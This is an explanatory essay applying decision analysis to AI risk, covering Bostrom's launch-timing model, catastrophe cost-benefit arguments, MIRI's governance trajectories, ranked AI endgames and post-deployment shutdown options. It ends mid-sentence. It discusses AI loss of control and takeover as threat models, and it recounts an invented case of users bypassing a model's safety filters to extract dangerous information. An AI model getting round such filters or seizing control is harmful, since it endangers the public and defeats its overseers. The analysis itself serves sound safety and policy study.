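All four formulas rank the outcomes C, A, E, D, B, but they can lead to different choices because they imply different attitudes to risk. Someone who uses V itself is *risk-neutral* about points and would be indifferent between 50 points for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Someone who uses either of the last two formulas is *risk-averse* and would prefer the certain 50, while someone who uses the first would prefer the gamble. At p = 0.8, a risk-neutral decision-maker would choose a staged rollout, and one who used the last formula would shut the system down.

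Analysts can't find out which formula fits a person by asking only about outcomes that are certain, so they have to ask about gambles. The most direct question is what the probability of A would have to be for a gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as E for certain. The answer is the break-even probability, and analysts need no weights to find it. The constants in Keeney's multiplicative utility function come from questions of this kind. People may find such questions hard when one of the outcomes is a catastrophe, but a developer that releases a system has answered them in practice.

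### Likelihood as one more criterion

Adding likelihood to the table as another weighted criterion, a common shortcut, can put risks in the wrong order. A 1 per cent chance of losing 100 has an expected loss of 1, while a 50 per cent chance of losing 10 has an expected loss of 5, so the second risk is worse on average. An equal-weight average of severity and likelihood ranks the first risk as worse, scoring it (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5 and the second (10 + 50)/2 = 30.

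Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no single weight ranks every pair of risks correctly. For these two risks, severity must have less than about 35 per cent of the weight. But suppose a second pair consists of a loss of 20 with a probability of 80 per cent and a loss of 10 with a probability of 90 per cent. Their expected losses are 16 and 9, and severity must have more than 50 per cent of the weight to rank them correctly.

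The formula fails because severity and likelihood are not preferentially independent. An increase in likelihood matters a great deal if the loss is large and not at all if there is no loss. With equal weights, a harmless event that is certain to happen scores 50, the same as a catastrophe that cannot happen. Multiplying severity by likelihood avoids this. If an option could cause several losses, the analyst adds the products to get the expected loss.

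In a table of outcomes, the shortcut can move B, the loss of control, up the ranking as it becomes more probable, if likelier outcomes earn more points. Likelihood belongs in the step from ranking outcomes to comparing options, where a more probable B makes a wide release worse.

### Reasons for leaving probabilities out

The best reason for omitting probabilities is that nobody knows them. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), which proposes how United States agencies should assess extreme risks, traces this view to John Maynard Keynes. In 1937 Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war. Later writers call this *deep uncertainty*. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King apply the idea to pandemics, nuclear annihilation and subjection to robots, and think people can discuss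 these only through stories.

Phillips-Robins argues that practical policy cannot avoid judgments of probability. People who refuse to put a probability on a terrorist attack still take the subway to work, so they act as if the probability were small. Any choice a regulator makes, including doing nothing, is also an implicit bet. He adds that human biases are a reason to make better estimates, since biases affect rules of thumb just as much.

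This shows that any choice implicitly treats p as above or below a threshold, but it doesn't produce a usable estimate of p. In the running example, a developer that picks a staged rollout over shutdown acts as if p were above 0.70, which is compatible with both 0.71 and 0.99. An observer would need to know the developer's utilities to infer even that. A regulator with no idea whether p is above or below 0.70 still needs some way to decide.

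A second reason to leave probabilities out is that people dispute them, as the experts in the Delphi study of AI risks did. Readers who would otherwise have accepted a table's scores might reject it because it included one contested number. But a dispute affects the choice only if the estimates fall on opposite sides of a break-even point. With the original weights, two advisers who put p at 0.75 and 0.90 would both recommend a staged rollout, and they would find this out only by discussing probabilities.

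The third reason is that the probability depends on the choice. More people attack a widely released system, for instance, and a staged rollout may reveal a flaw while the developer can still fix it. Estimating a separate probability for each option solves this. The break-even points with shutdown stay the same, but staged rollout no longer automatically beats wide release.

### Choosing without probabilities

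*Maximin* chooses the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* looks instead at how much worse each option turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. With the original weights, the figures are:

| Option | Total if sound | Total if not | Regret if sound | Regret if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 74 | 9 | 3 | 61 |
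| Staged rollout | 77 | 54 | 0 | 16 |
| Shutdown | 70 | 70 | 7 | 0 |

Both rules choose shutdown, whose worst total is 70 and largest regret is 7. With the weights 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, both choose staged rollout. The worst totals are then 18 for wide release, 48 for staged rollout and 40 for shutdown, and the largest regrets are 30, 16 and 46. Dropping the probabilities therefore doesn't make a decision less dependent on the weights.

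Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. With the original weights, it would still choose shutdown even if the system were 99.9 per cent certain to be sound. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, but that maximin rejects because there is a 0.001 per cent chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. He also argues that the rule gives no guidance when every policy leaves some chance of the worst outcome, as every pandemic policy does.

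The same thing could happen in the running example. Suppose a competitor might release a similar system after a shutdown and lose control of it, an outcome that scores 0 on every criterion. The worst case for shutdown is then 0, and staged rollout becomes the maximin choice. If the competitor could do the same during a staged rollout or a wide release, all three options have a worst case of 0 and tie under maximin.

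Minimax regret is less extreme, but adding an option nobody would choose can change its result. This is another form of rank reversal, this time among options. For example, a fourth option in the table above might be worth 90 if the system is sound and 5 if it isn't. Adding it raises the largest regret for shutdown to 20, while the largest for staged rollout stays at 16, so staged rollout now ranks first. The new option comes last, with a largest regret of 65.

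*Probability ranges* let the analyst use what the evaluators do know. If they agree that p is between 0.6 and 0.9, the expected total is 48 to 67.5 for wide release and 67.8 to 74.7 for staged rollout. Wide release is worse than shutdown throughout the range, so the analyst can eliminate it. The range doesn't settle the choice between staged rollout and shutdown. A cautious decision-maker might then compare their lowest expected totals, 67.8 for staged rollout and 70 for shutdown, and choose shutdown.

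*Robust decision making* goes further and varies all the doubtful assumptions together. The analyst looks for an option that does acceptably well across many combinations, then examines the cases where it does badly. The next table is a small example with three sets of weights and two values of p. Each entry shows how many points an option falls short of the best one.

| Weights | p | Wide release | Staged rollout | Shutdown |
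|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Original | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Developer's (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 19.0 |
| Developer's | 0.9 | 0 | 11.4 | 39.2 |
| Risk-bearers' (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.5 | 56.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| Risk-bearers' | 0.9 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 0 |

Shutdown is best in three of the six cases and staged rollout in two, but staged rollout is never more than 20.5 points behind. It does worst when the system may well be unsound and the outcomes are judged by the people who would bear the risk. Knowing this is more useful to a decision-maker than knowing a single winner, although the comparison assumes that a point means the same under each set of weights. The results also depend on which cases the analyst chooses, and any release would look much worse in a table with p = 0.1.

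### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Some authors put explicit probabilities into the decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves, given that the launch might kill everyone. He considers only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view, and leaves future generations for later work. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without the launch everyone now alive will die of something else.

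His simplest model has two options. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 per cent.

This is a break-even probability like those in the running example, with utilities of 1,400, 0 and 40. It depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the probability would fall to 33 per cent.

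#### How long to wait

The second model lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer. The yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fraction g each year, so at time t it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Life expectancy is the years people expect to live before the launch plus the years they expect after it:

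E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. This means launching as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, this limit is about 19 per cent. If it cuts the risk by 50 per cent a year, the limit is about 3 per cent, because waiting achieves more. If it cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the limit is 69 per cent, because people would die of old age while waiting for small improvements.

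Bostrom then adds three refinements. The first counts future years for less, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The second makes life after a successful launch twice as good. The third gives each extra year less value the longer a life already is. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong lists the best delays, which are as follows when safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year:

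| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| With 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

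The longest delays come from combining a high initial risk with slow progress. With discounting and progress of 0.1 per cent a year, an initial risk of 80 per cent justifies waiting 612 years. At least one entry in the basic table is wrong. A reader on the forum noticed that the table lists 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, but the formula gives 31.4.

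#### Attitude to risk in the model

The last refinement converts years of life into utility. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once, although the average number of years is the same. He uses a standard formula in which the utility of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ), with γ = 0.26 taken from research in health economics. Doubling a person's remaining years then multiplies their utility by 1.67. A half chance of doubling them has only 0.84 times the utility of the years the person already has, so the person refuses the toss.

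Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion does not radically change the results. That seems too strong, since γ = 0.26 is fairly mild. In the two-option model without discounting, it lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 93 per cent, whereas γ = 0.8 would lower it to 51 per cent. With γ at 1 or above, utility falls without limit as the length of a life approaches zero, so no chance of immediate death would be acceptable. That can't be right, because people accept such chances whenever they travel by car. The recommendation therefore depends a good deal on a parameter that researchers estimated from much smaller gambles.

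#### A pause late in development

A later model separates the time before anyone can build the system from the time after. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after a system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for about a year and then slow. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

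He also models safety tests. At the start of this pause, the decision-maker does not know whether the risk is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five levels in between. A system with a risk of r fails each test with probability r, and a new test takes place whenever safety work has cut the risk by another 20 per cent. The decision-maker therefore needs a policy that depends on the test results rather than a fixed date. Responding to results can also help in the running example. With the developer's weights, wide release beats staged rollout if p is above 0.65. But if the developer could start with a staged rollout and switch to a wide release once that had worked, the expected total would be 48 + 38p, compared with 18 + 68p for releasing widely at once. If the delay does no harm, starting in stages is then better for any p below 1.

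Bostrom says that his models alone do not support any policy. Nobody controls the date of launch, and a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. He considers a pause by a leading developer less dangerous than a government ban, because the developer's pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months.

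#### Published objections

The most common objection concerns who and what the model counts. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations and for measuring people's well-being instead of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Jan Kulveit argued similarly, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people alive today want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is worth studying as one part of a more complicated ethics, though he does not regard it as the whole truth.

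A reader of the forum version showed how much this choice matters. With an initial risk of 20 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, the best delay in the basic model is 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations, they could wait 11 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 per cent. With the same sacrifice, every delay in the basic table becomes at least four years.

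Another reader objected that the model treats a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97 per cent of people for certain. Most people would find the second monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the 97 per cent limit describes only life expectancy, so he does not claim that such a risk is acceptable. He added that a lottery that deliberately kills people may be wrong for other reasons, even if the numbers are the same.

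Several readers named outcomes that the model omits. A superintelligence might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, or it might extend only the lives of the rich. Medicine might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom examines this effect and accepts that it could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Assigning probabilities to the outcomes already in a table can't make up for leaving these out.

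If the model were run again a year later, the recommended wait would be a year shorter, because the risk would have fallen while the level of risk at which launching is recommended would not have changed. A reader's criticism that the model would postpone the launch for ever, by giving the same wait each time, therefore fails. Bostrom does see a separate danger of endless delay, because the people in charge may always prefer to wait a little longer.

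The model's average also hides a conflict between people. Old and seriously ill people have less time to wait, so Bostrom expects the best launch date for them to be earlier than for young and healthy people. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the delay. As with the weights on safety and benefit, someone has to decide how much each person's interests count before the formula can produce a date.

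### The cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also leave future generations out of their main argument, but that argument is for more spending on safety. They worry that arguments based on the distant future could require extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept. They believe that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending.

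They begin with published estimates, mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, of the risks over the next 100 years: 10 per cent for an AI disaster, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent.

Spread evenly over ten decades, this risk is about 1.85 per cent per decade. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. A given person's chance of dying in one in the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 × 1.85 per cent, or about 1 per cent. For an American, that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

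A cost-benefit analysis then puts a price on reducing this risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a programme would lower each American's risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, a reduction of 1 in 10,000. If the government values preventing one death at $10 million, the programme is worth $1,000 per person, or $340 billion for 340 million people. A programme that cost $34 billion would still be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by only 1 in 100,000. Shulman and Thornley can therefore say that their estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value.

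They concede that the AI estimate is the most speculative of the three. The median answer in the survey of machine learning researchers that they cite was a 5 per cent chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is half of Ord's figure. Answers to an earlier survey had changed implausibly with small changes in wording. The figures are also based on the assumption that the risk is the same in every decade, although the most dangerous period for AI could come later.

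Ord gets his 10 per cent by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. A government deciding how much to spend on safety can use the 10 per cent figure, but a developer deciding whether to launch human-level AI needs the 20 per cent figure, because launching means that it has arrived. In Bostrom's basic model, an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year leads to a wait of 8 months before launching.

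The two papers mostly answer different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom asks how long to delay an AI that could also save lives, so in his model more people die the longer we wait, while Shulman and Thornley ask whether to spend money on protection. A government could act on both arguments by funding safety research heavily, since faster progress on safety raises life expectancy in Bostrom's model too.

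### When very small or very large numbers take over

Phillips-Robins defends cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risks but warns officials against relying on it alone. One problem is that many disasters have a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which extreme events are far more common than in a bell curve. He gives the example of the American stock market, where the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 index from 1871 to 2021 was about 50 per cent. Under a bell curve with the same average and spread, the expected maximum would be about 16 per cent.

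The shape of the tail can matter more than the best estimate. In one projection, there is a 5 per cent chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. On a bell curve, nearly all of that 5 per cent lies just above five degrees, but with a fat tail the chance of exceeding ten degrees is more than 1 per cent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under common assumptions about risk aversion, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. An analyst can avoid this by assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, but the result then depends on that limit.

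The second problem is *fanaticism*, where a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss outweighs everything else. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion. By that estimate, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and suggesting that an experiment could destroy the Earth might be enough to stop it. But it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Most people would prefer a 99.999 per cent chance of saving a million lives to saving one life for certain. If they keep accepting slightly worse odds for a much larger gain, each step looks like an improvement, but they end up with an almost hopeless gamble.

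His solution is to give an estimate less weight as the claimed benefit grows. A programme may plausibly save ten lives, but an estimate that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the analysis. He would also require officials to explain in words why a policy makes sense whenever the case for it depends on a very small probability of a very large effect.

Bostrom's simplest model has this problem on the benefit side. If a successful launch gave people a million years of life instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk of killing everyone would rise from 97 to 99.996 per cent, leaving a 1 in 25,000 chance of success. The launch would look better without any new evidence that it would succeed. Bostrom chose 1,400 years as an illustration, and his later models limit the effect by discounting distant years.

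## Published comparisons of AI futures and shutdown choices

Most published comparisons of AI futures rate them with words such as "high" and "low", or put them in order, without calculating a weighted sum. These comparisons are easier to read than a table of numbers, but they still depend on somebody's choice of what to compare, which criteria to use and how to weight them. For each comparison, it helps to ask whether it ranks outcomes or options, which criteria and weights it uses, whether the criteria overlap, who supplied the scores, and where the probabilities appear.

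### MIRI's four trajectories

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses that AI development might take. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The four trajectories are:

- *Off switch and halt.* Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Later they use them to halt frontier development, possibly for decades.
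- *US national project.* The American government races to build superintelligence and to control AI development worldwide.
- *Light touch.* Companies go on developing AI with little government intervention, much as they do now.
- *Threat of sabotage.* Great powers keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of four harms under each scenario. *Loss of control* means that AI disempowers humanity, which they think would probably end in extinction. *Misuse* covers acts such as a terrorist attack with a biological weapon. *War* means a catastrophic conflict between great powers. *Bad lock-in* means that harmful conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable world dictatorship.

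| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

They give no weights, but none are needed to rank the halt first, because it dominates each of the others. Threat of sabotage also dominates the national project. Where light touch ranks relative to those two depends on the weights, since it is better than both on war and worse on misuse.

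The harms have some causes in common. For example, both misuse and loss of control become more likely if dangerous AI spreads to more groups. As with other correlated criteria, this overlap alone is no reason to drop a harm from the comparison.

On the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that the table in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* puts extinction alongside wars and misuse, from which people might recover. A co-author agreed, but noted that readers can set their own priorities. He suggested that people who care most about the long-term future should probably treat loss of control as the worst harm, followed perhaps by lock-in, then misuse and war.

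This suggestion is nearly a set of weights. If misuse and war count equally, and a step from low to mid is worth the same as a step from mid to high, threat of sabotage comes second, light touch third and the national project last. Light touch and the national project swap places if misuse has more weight than the average of war and lock-in. The reader's objection can therefore change the order of the lower places, but the halt stays first.

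The three-level scale also hides the size of the differences. MIRI's *Summary*, from April 2026, describes light touch as perhaps only slightly less likely than the national project to lead to war or authoritarian lock-in. The table shows each difference as a full step, from high to mid.

#### The missing column for benefits

The four columns cover only harms, so delaying or giving up the benefits of AI does not worsen a trajectory's ratings. Barnett and Scher list "slow AI benefits" as a disadvantage of the halt and "fast economic benefit" as an advantage of light touch, but neither affects the ratings.

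MIRI chose these criteria because it wants to avoid any strategy with a substantial risk of catastrophe. This works like a minimum standard, and in its view only the halt meets it. MIRI also sees the halt as temporary, lasting until researchers have good reason to believe that development can resume safely. It adds that many AI activities would probably stay legal during a long moratorium, including narrow systems that help with biological and medical problems.

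The critics on LessWrong disputed the severity of the harms and the feasibility of a halt, but did not press the point about benefits. A hypothetical extension of the table shows how much benefits could matter. It scores low, mid and high risk as 100, 50 and 0, weights the four harms equally, and adds a benefit column with 100 for light touch and 0 for the halt. Light touch overtakes the halt once benefit has more than 38 per cent of the weight. At that point, the decision-maker values the whole gain in benefit two and a half times as much as lowering the risk of losing control from high to low.

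Anyone who takes "high" to mean that extinction is probable would refuse that trade, so the missing column changes little for them, but someone who takes it to mean a 1% chance might well accept. Readers can't tell from the ratings which interpretation is right, because Barnett and Scher define risk as a combination of likelihood and severity and give no figure for either.

MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. Barnett and Scher may have had a different figure in mind, since they wrote for their team and not for MIRI as a whole. The level of risk matters even to someone who counts benefits, because the best delay in Bostrom's timing model depends heavily on the initial risk.

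#### A halt that works and a halt that people attempt

Unlike the other three rows, the halt's row rates only a version that works, because Barnett and Scher define the halt as a coordinated moratorium that governments collectively enforce. They rate the national project, for example, by how it would probably turn out, including the danger that it loses control of what it builds. In the running example, this would be like comparing C, the staged rollout that works, with all the possible outcomes of releasing widely.

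They list "difficult to implement" among the halt's disadvantages, and in an appendix they name its political and technical feasibility as assumptions that readers may reject. One LessWrong reader did reject them, arguing that a single country or company could break a long pause and that others would struggle to verify compliance. The reply was that governments can change these conditions, for instance by getting rid of advanced AI chips, which would make dangerous work slow and easy to detect.

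The value of attempting a halt depends on how it would fail. If a failed halt returned the world to light touch, trying would be at least as good as not trying on all four harms, however small the chance of success. If it slowed only the most careful developers, it could leave the world worse off than before, and the decision would depend on the probability of success.

Governments may also care about criteria that the table leaves out. Another reader suspected that most states currently fear a rival with advanced AI more than they fear misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with people's interests. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals would add a column for relative power, and the halt might then no longer dominate for that government.

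### An earlier comparison that depends on the state of the world

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies for AI that could transform the economy. It gives a verdict for each combination of two unknowns rather than a single ranking. One unknown is the *timeline*, the number of years until AI can replace a human remote worker at any important task. The other is how hard *alignment* is, which means making powerful AI do what people intend.

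| Strategy | What it involves | When it does best |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | Regulation and defensive technology, with several developers | Longer timelines and easier alignment |
| Strategic advantage | The United States or an alliance races to get ahead and stay ahead | Shorter timelines or moderately difficult alignment, especially if cooperation is unlikely |
| Global moratorium | Countries jointly stop development above a certain capability | Very difficult alignment or extremely short timelines |

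They counted under five years as short and over 20 as long, and graded the difficulty of alignment from 1, where current techniques are enough, to 10, where it may be impossible. This comparison separates the strategies, which are options, from the two unknowns, which are circumstances nobody can choose. The MIRI table mixes options and circumstances. As in the earlier split between a sound and an unsound system, the best option depends on the facts.

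The criteria are ranked, and the later ones matter once a strategy has met the earlier ones. A strategy should first prevent extinction and futures with more suffering than flourishing, then the lock-in of authoritarian values, and then any unnecessary lock-in, even of good values. Finally, it should leave room for moral progress.

Taken literally, the list sets a strict priority, but SammyDMartin and colleagues also wanted it to help with trade-offs between risks such as global war and stable authoritarian rule. Those trade-offs require either weights or a threshold below which a risk is small enough to ignore.

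#### Verdicts that start with "if"

A reader objected that cooperative development is best only if alignment is almost certainly easy. The reader argued that even a modest chance that it is hard should favour a moratorium, because misaligned AI would do far more damage than a delay. One author replied that each verdict assumes the facts are known, and accepted that weighting the outcomes by their likelihood would probably favour the moratorium more.

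He argued that a moratorium could do harm beyond delay. If alignment is feasible, in his view, a half-successful moratorium is the worst result of all, because it takes away careful developers' chance to build defences and leaves others free to build something dangerous.

Both arguments fit in a small invented example. Suppose that cooperative development is worth 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard. A moratorium is worth 70 if it holds and 0 if it collapses, whatever the difficulty of alignment. If h is the chance that it holds, cooperative development is better when

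P(easy) > 0.7h.

If the moratorium is certain to hold, cooperative development is the better choice only if the chance that alignment is easy exceeds 70 per cent. If the moratorium is as likely to collapse as to hold, the threshold falls to 35 per cent. Two people who agree about alignment can therefore prefer different strategies if they disagree about whether the moratorium will hold.

The published verdicts omit h. SammyDMartin and colleagues thought the moratorium was the hardest of the three strategies to bring about, but assumed that all three were feasible. They also assumed a reader with no prior preference among the strategies. These assumptions isolate the effect of timelines and alignment, but a government choosing a policy would also have to account for the chance of failure.

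The comparison leaves out two further unknowns because they were expected to correlate with the ones it includes. A long timeline tends to mean a gradual rise in AI capabilities, and harder alignment tends to favour attackers over defenders. The comparison has no separate verdict for exceptions to the first pattern, such as a sudden leap in capabilities after thirty slow years.

### Twelve endings in order of preference

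*Ranking the endgames of AI development*, a post on LessWrong, is a comparison of pure outcomes. The author sorted possible futures with a tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone creates artificial superintelligence (ASI) and whether AI takes over, and then ranked the twelve resulting categories by personal preference:

| Rank | Endgame | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASI eutopia | Aligned AI follows society's values and respects animals and possibly sentient AI |
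| 2 | Decentralised ASI | Many people or groups control a superintelligence |
| 3 | No ASI | People choose not to build superintelligence, or cannot |
| 4 | Semi-aligned ASI | Aligned AI follows society's values, but only humans benefit |
| 5 | ASI aligned to creators | AI serves the company or government that built it |
| 6 | Misaligned AI without takeover | AI has the wrong goals but does not seize power |
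| 7 | Takeover with good effects | AI rules, and people are better off than today |
| 8 | AI tyranny | AI rules, and people are worse off than today |
| 9 | Major catastrophe | A disaster sets technology back for at least a century |
| 10 | Everyone dies | More than 99.9 per cent of people die |
| 11 | S-risk | AI keeps people alive who would prefer to be dead |
| 12 | Hyper risk | AI deliberately maximises human suffering |

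"No ASI" is the closest equivalent of a shutdown, and it ranks third, above most futures in which superintelligence exists. Unlike the MIRI table, this ranking counts benefits, because the author judges a world largely by the average person's quality of life. An average can hide large differences between people, so the fifth category might contain a small group of very contented creators and many people with no say in how AI is used.

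The reason for ranking semi-aligned ASI fourth is also weak. The author moved it down the list because things like factory farms would survive in many such worlds. But they could also survive in a world without ASI, which ranks third. This order makes sense only if AI would make factory farming larger or more permanent, or if having no ASI is better for some other reason.

Life under AI rule counts as worth living if more than half of people would rather be alive than dead, so a fall in that share from 51 to 49 per cent would move a tyranny from eighth place to eleventh, below the death of nearly everyone. The author accepts that the broad categories overlap in value, so a good example of a lower category may be better than a bad example of a higher one.

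Readers found other problems with the boundaries between categories. One thought that the future in a work of fiction could reasonably go into any of four categories. The same reader noted that a major catastrophe is an event, not a final state, since humanity might recover or decline further. The author replied that the categories describe conditions likely to last for centuries, not forever. Even so, how bad a catastrophe is depends on what would probably follow it, so ranking it already involves judging probabilities.

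Otherwise the post gives no probabilities. It describes some endgames as "extremely unlikely", including the last, which would require someone to build an aligned AI but accidentally swap a plus and a minus in its goals. Such endgames belong in a list of possible outcomes, just as B, the loss of control, had to stay in the running example. But a reader cannot use the order to decide whether to build superintelligence. Suppose that building it leads either to the first endgame, worth 100, or to the tenth, worth 0. The published order allows the outcome with no ASI to be worth either 50 or 95. If it is worth 50, building is worthwhile when the chance of reaching the first endgame is above 50 per cent. If it is worth 95, that chance has to be above 95 per cent.

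### Restricting a model that people already use

Governments and developers more often face a smaller decision, about one system that turns out to be dangerous after release. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, set out what a developer could do at that point. They borrowed much of their procedure from cybersecurity, and grouped the possible responses into five categories:

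| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous outputs or limit how independently the model can act |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications or access to the web |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, delete it, or ban its return until an independent review |

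The responses apply only to models whose developers control access. Once other people have their own copies, none of these measures is enforceable.

Shutdown covers several options with different scores for reversibility. A developer can restore a model after withdrawing it from the market or cutting its power, but not after destroying every copy. Shutdown's reversibility score of 100 in the running example would be far too high for deletion.

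O'Brien and colleagues described two invented cases. In one, a company relaxes a limit on how many prompts users can send per hour, and people start running autonomous agents on its model. Some of the agents help to destabilise a small country's government, and others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved customers with safety-critical uses, then lifts it again some months later.

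In the other case, users of a leaked rival model learn to bypass a company's filters, and the company's model starts revealing dangerous information, including a way to develop airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access for approved customers, but concludes that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. A targeted restriction would have disrupted users less but would not have stopped the threat.

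#### What an emergency shutdown costs

A sudden shutdown can break the applications that customers have built on a model and send those customers to a competitor. In some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The developer loses money and reputation, and careful companies may fall behind careless ones. O'Brien and colleagues therefore thought that developers might need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to shut a model down when they should.

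Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it.

If a hospital uses the system, an analyst could count the harm from switching it off under either safety or lost benefits, but not both.

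O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to set triggers in advance, but gave no formula for them. A simple one follows from expected losses. Let q be the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe if it keeps running, L the loss from that catastrophe, and c the certain loss from a shutdown. If the shutdown would prevent the catastrophe, it is worthwhile when

q > c/L.

With invented losses of 50 for a shutdown and 10,000 for a catastrophe, the developer should shut the system down once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.5 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues also recommended preparing fallbacks, such as a less capable model or human operators. If these reduced the loss from a shutdown from 50 to 5, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent. Good fallbacks therefore allow a developer to act on much weaker evidence and reduce the harm from a false alarm.

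In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions of this kind already in place, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had mainly considered problems that appear after release.

### Two diagnostic systems and the weight on accuracy

Only one of these comparisons uses an explicit weighted sum. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) combines multi-criteria analysis with axiology, the philosophical study of value. Its main example is a hypothetical choice between two AI systems for medical diagnosis. System A learned from extensive patient records, which makes it more accurate but puts privacy at risk, and it works better for some groups of patients than for others. System B uses less data and protects it better. The researchers scored both from 1 to 4:

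| | Accuracy | Privacy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| System B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If accuracy has a weight of a, the other two criteria share 1 − a. System A's total is 4a + 2(1 − a) = 2 + 2a, and System B's is 3a + 4(1 − a) = 4 − a. A wins when

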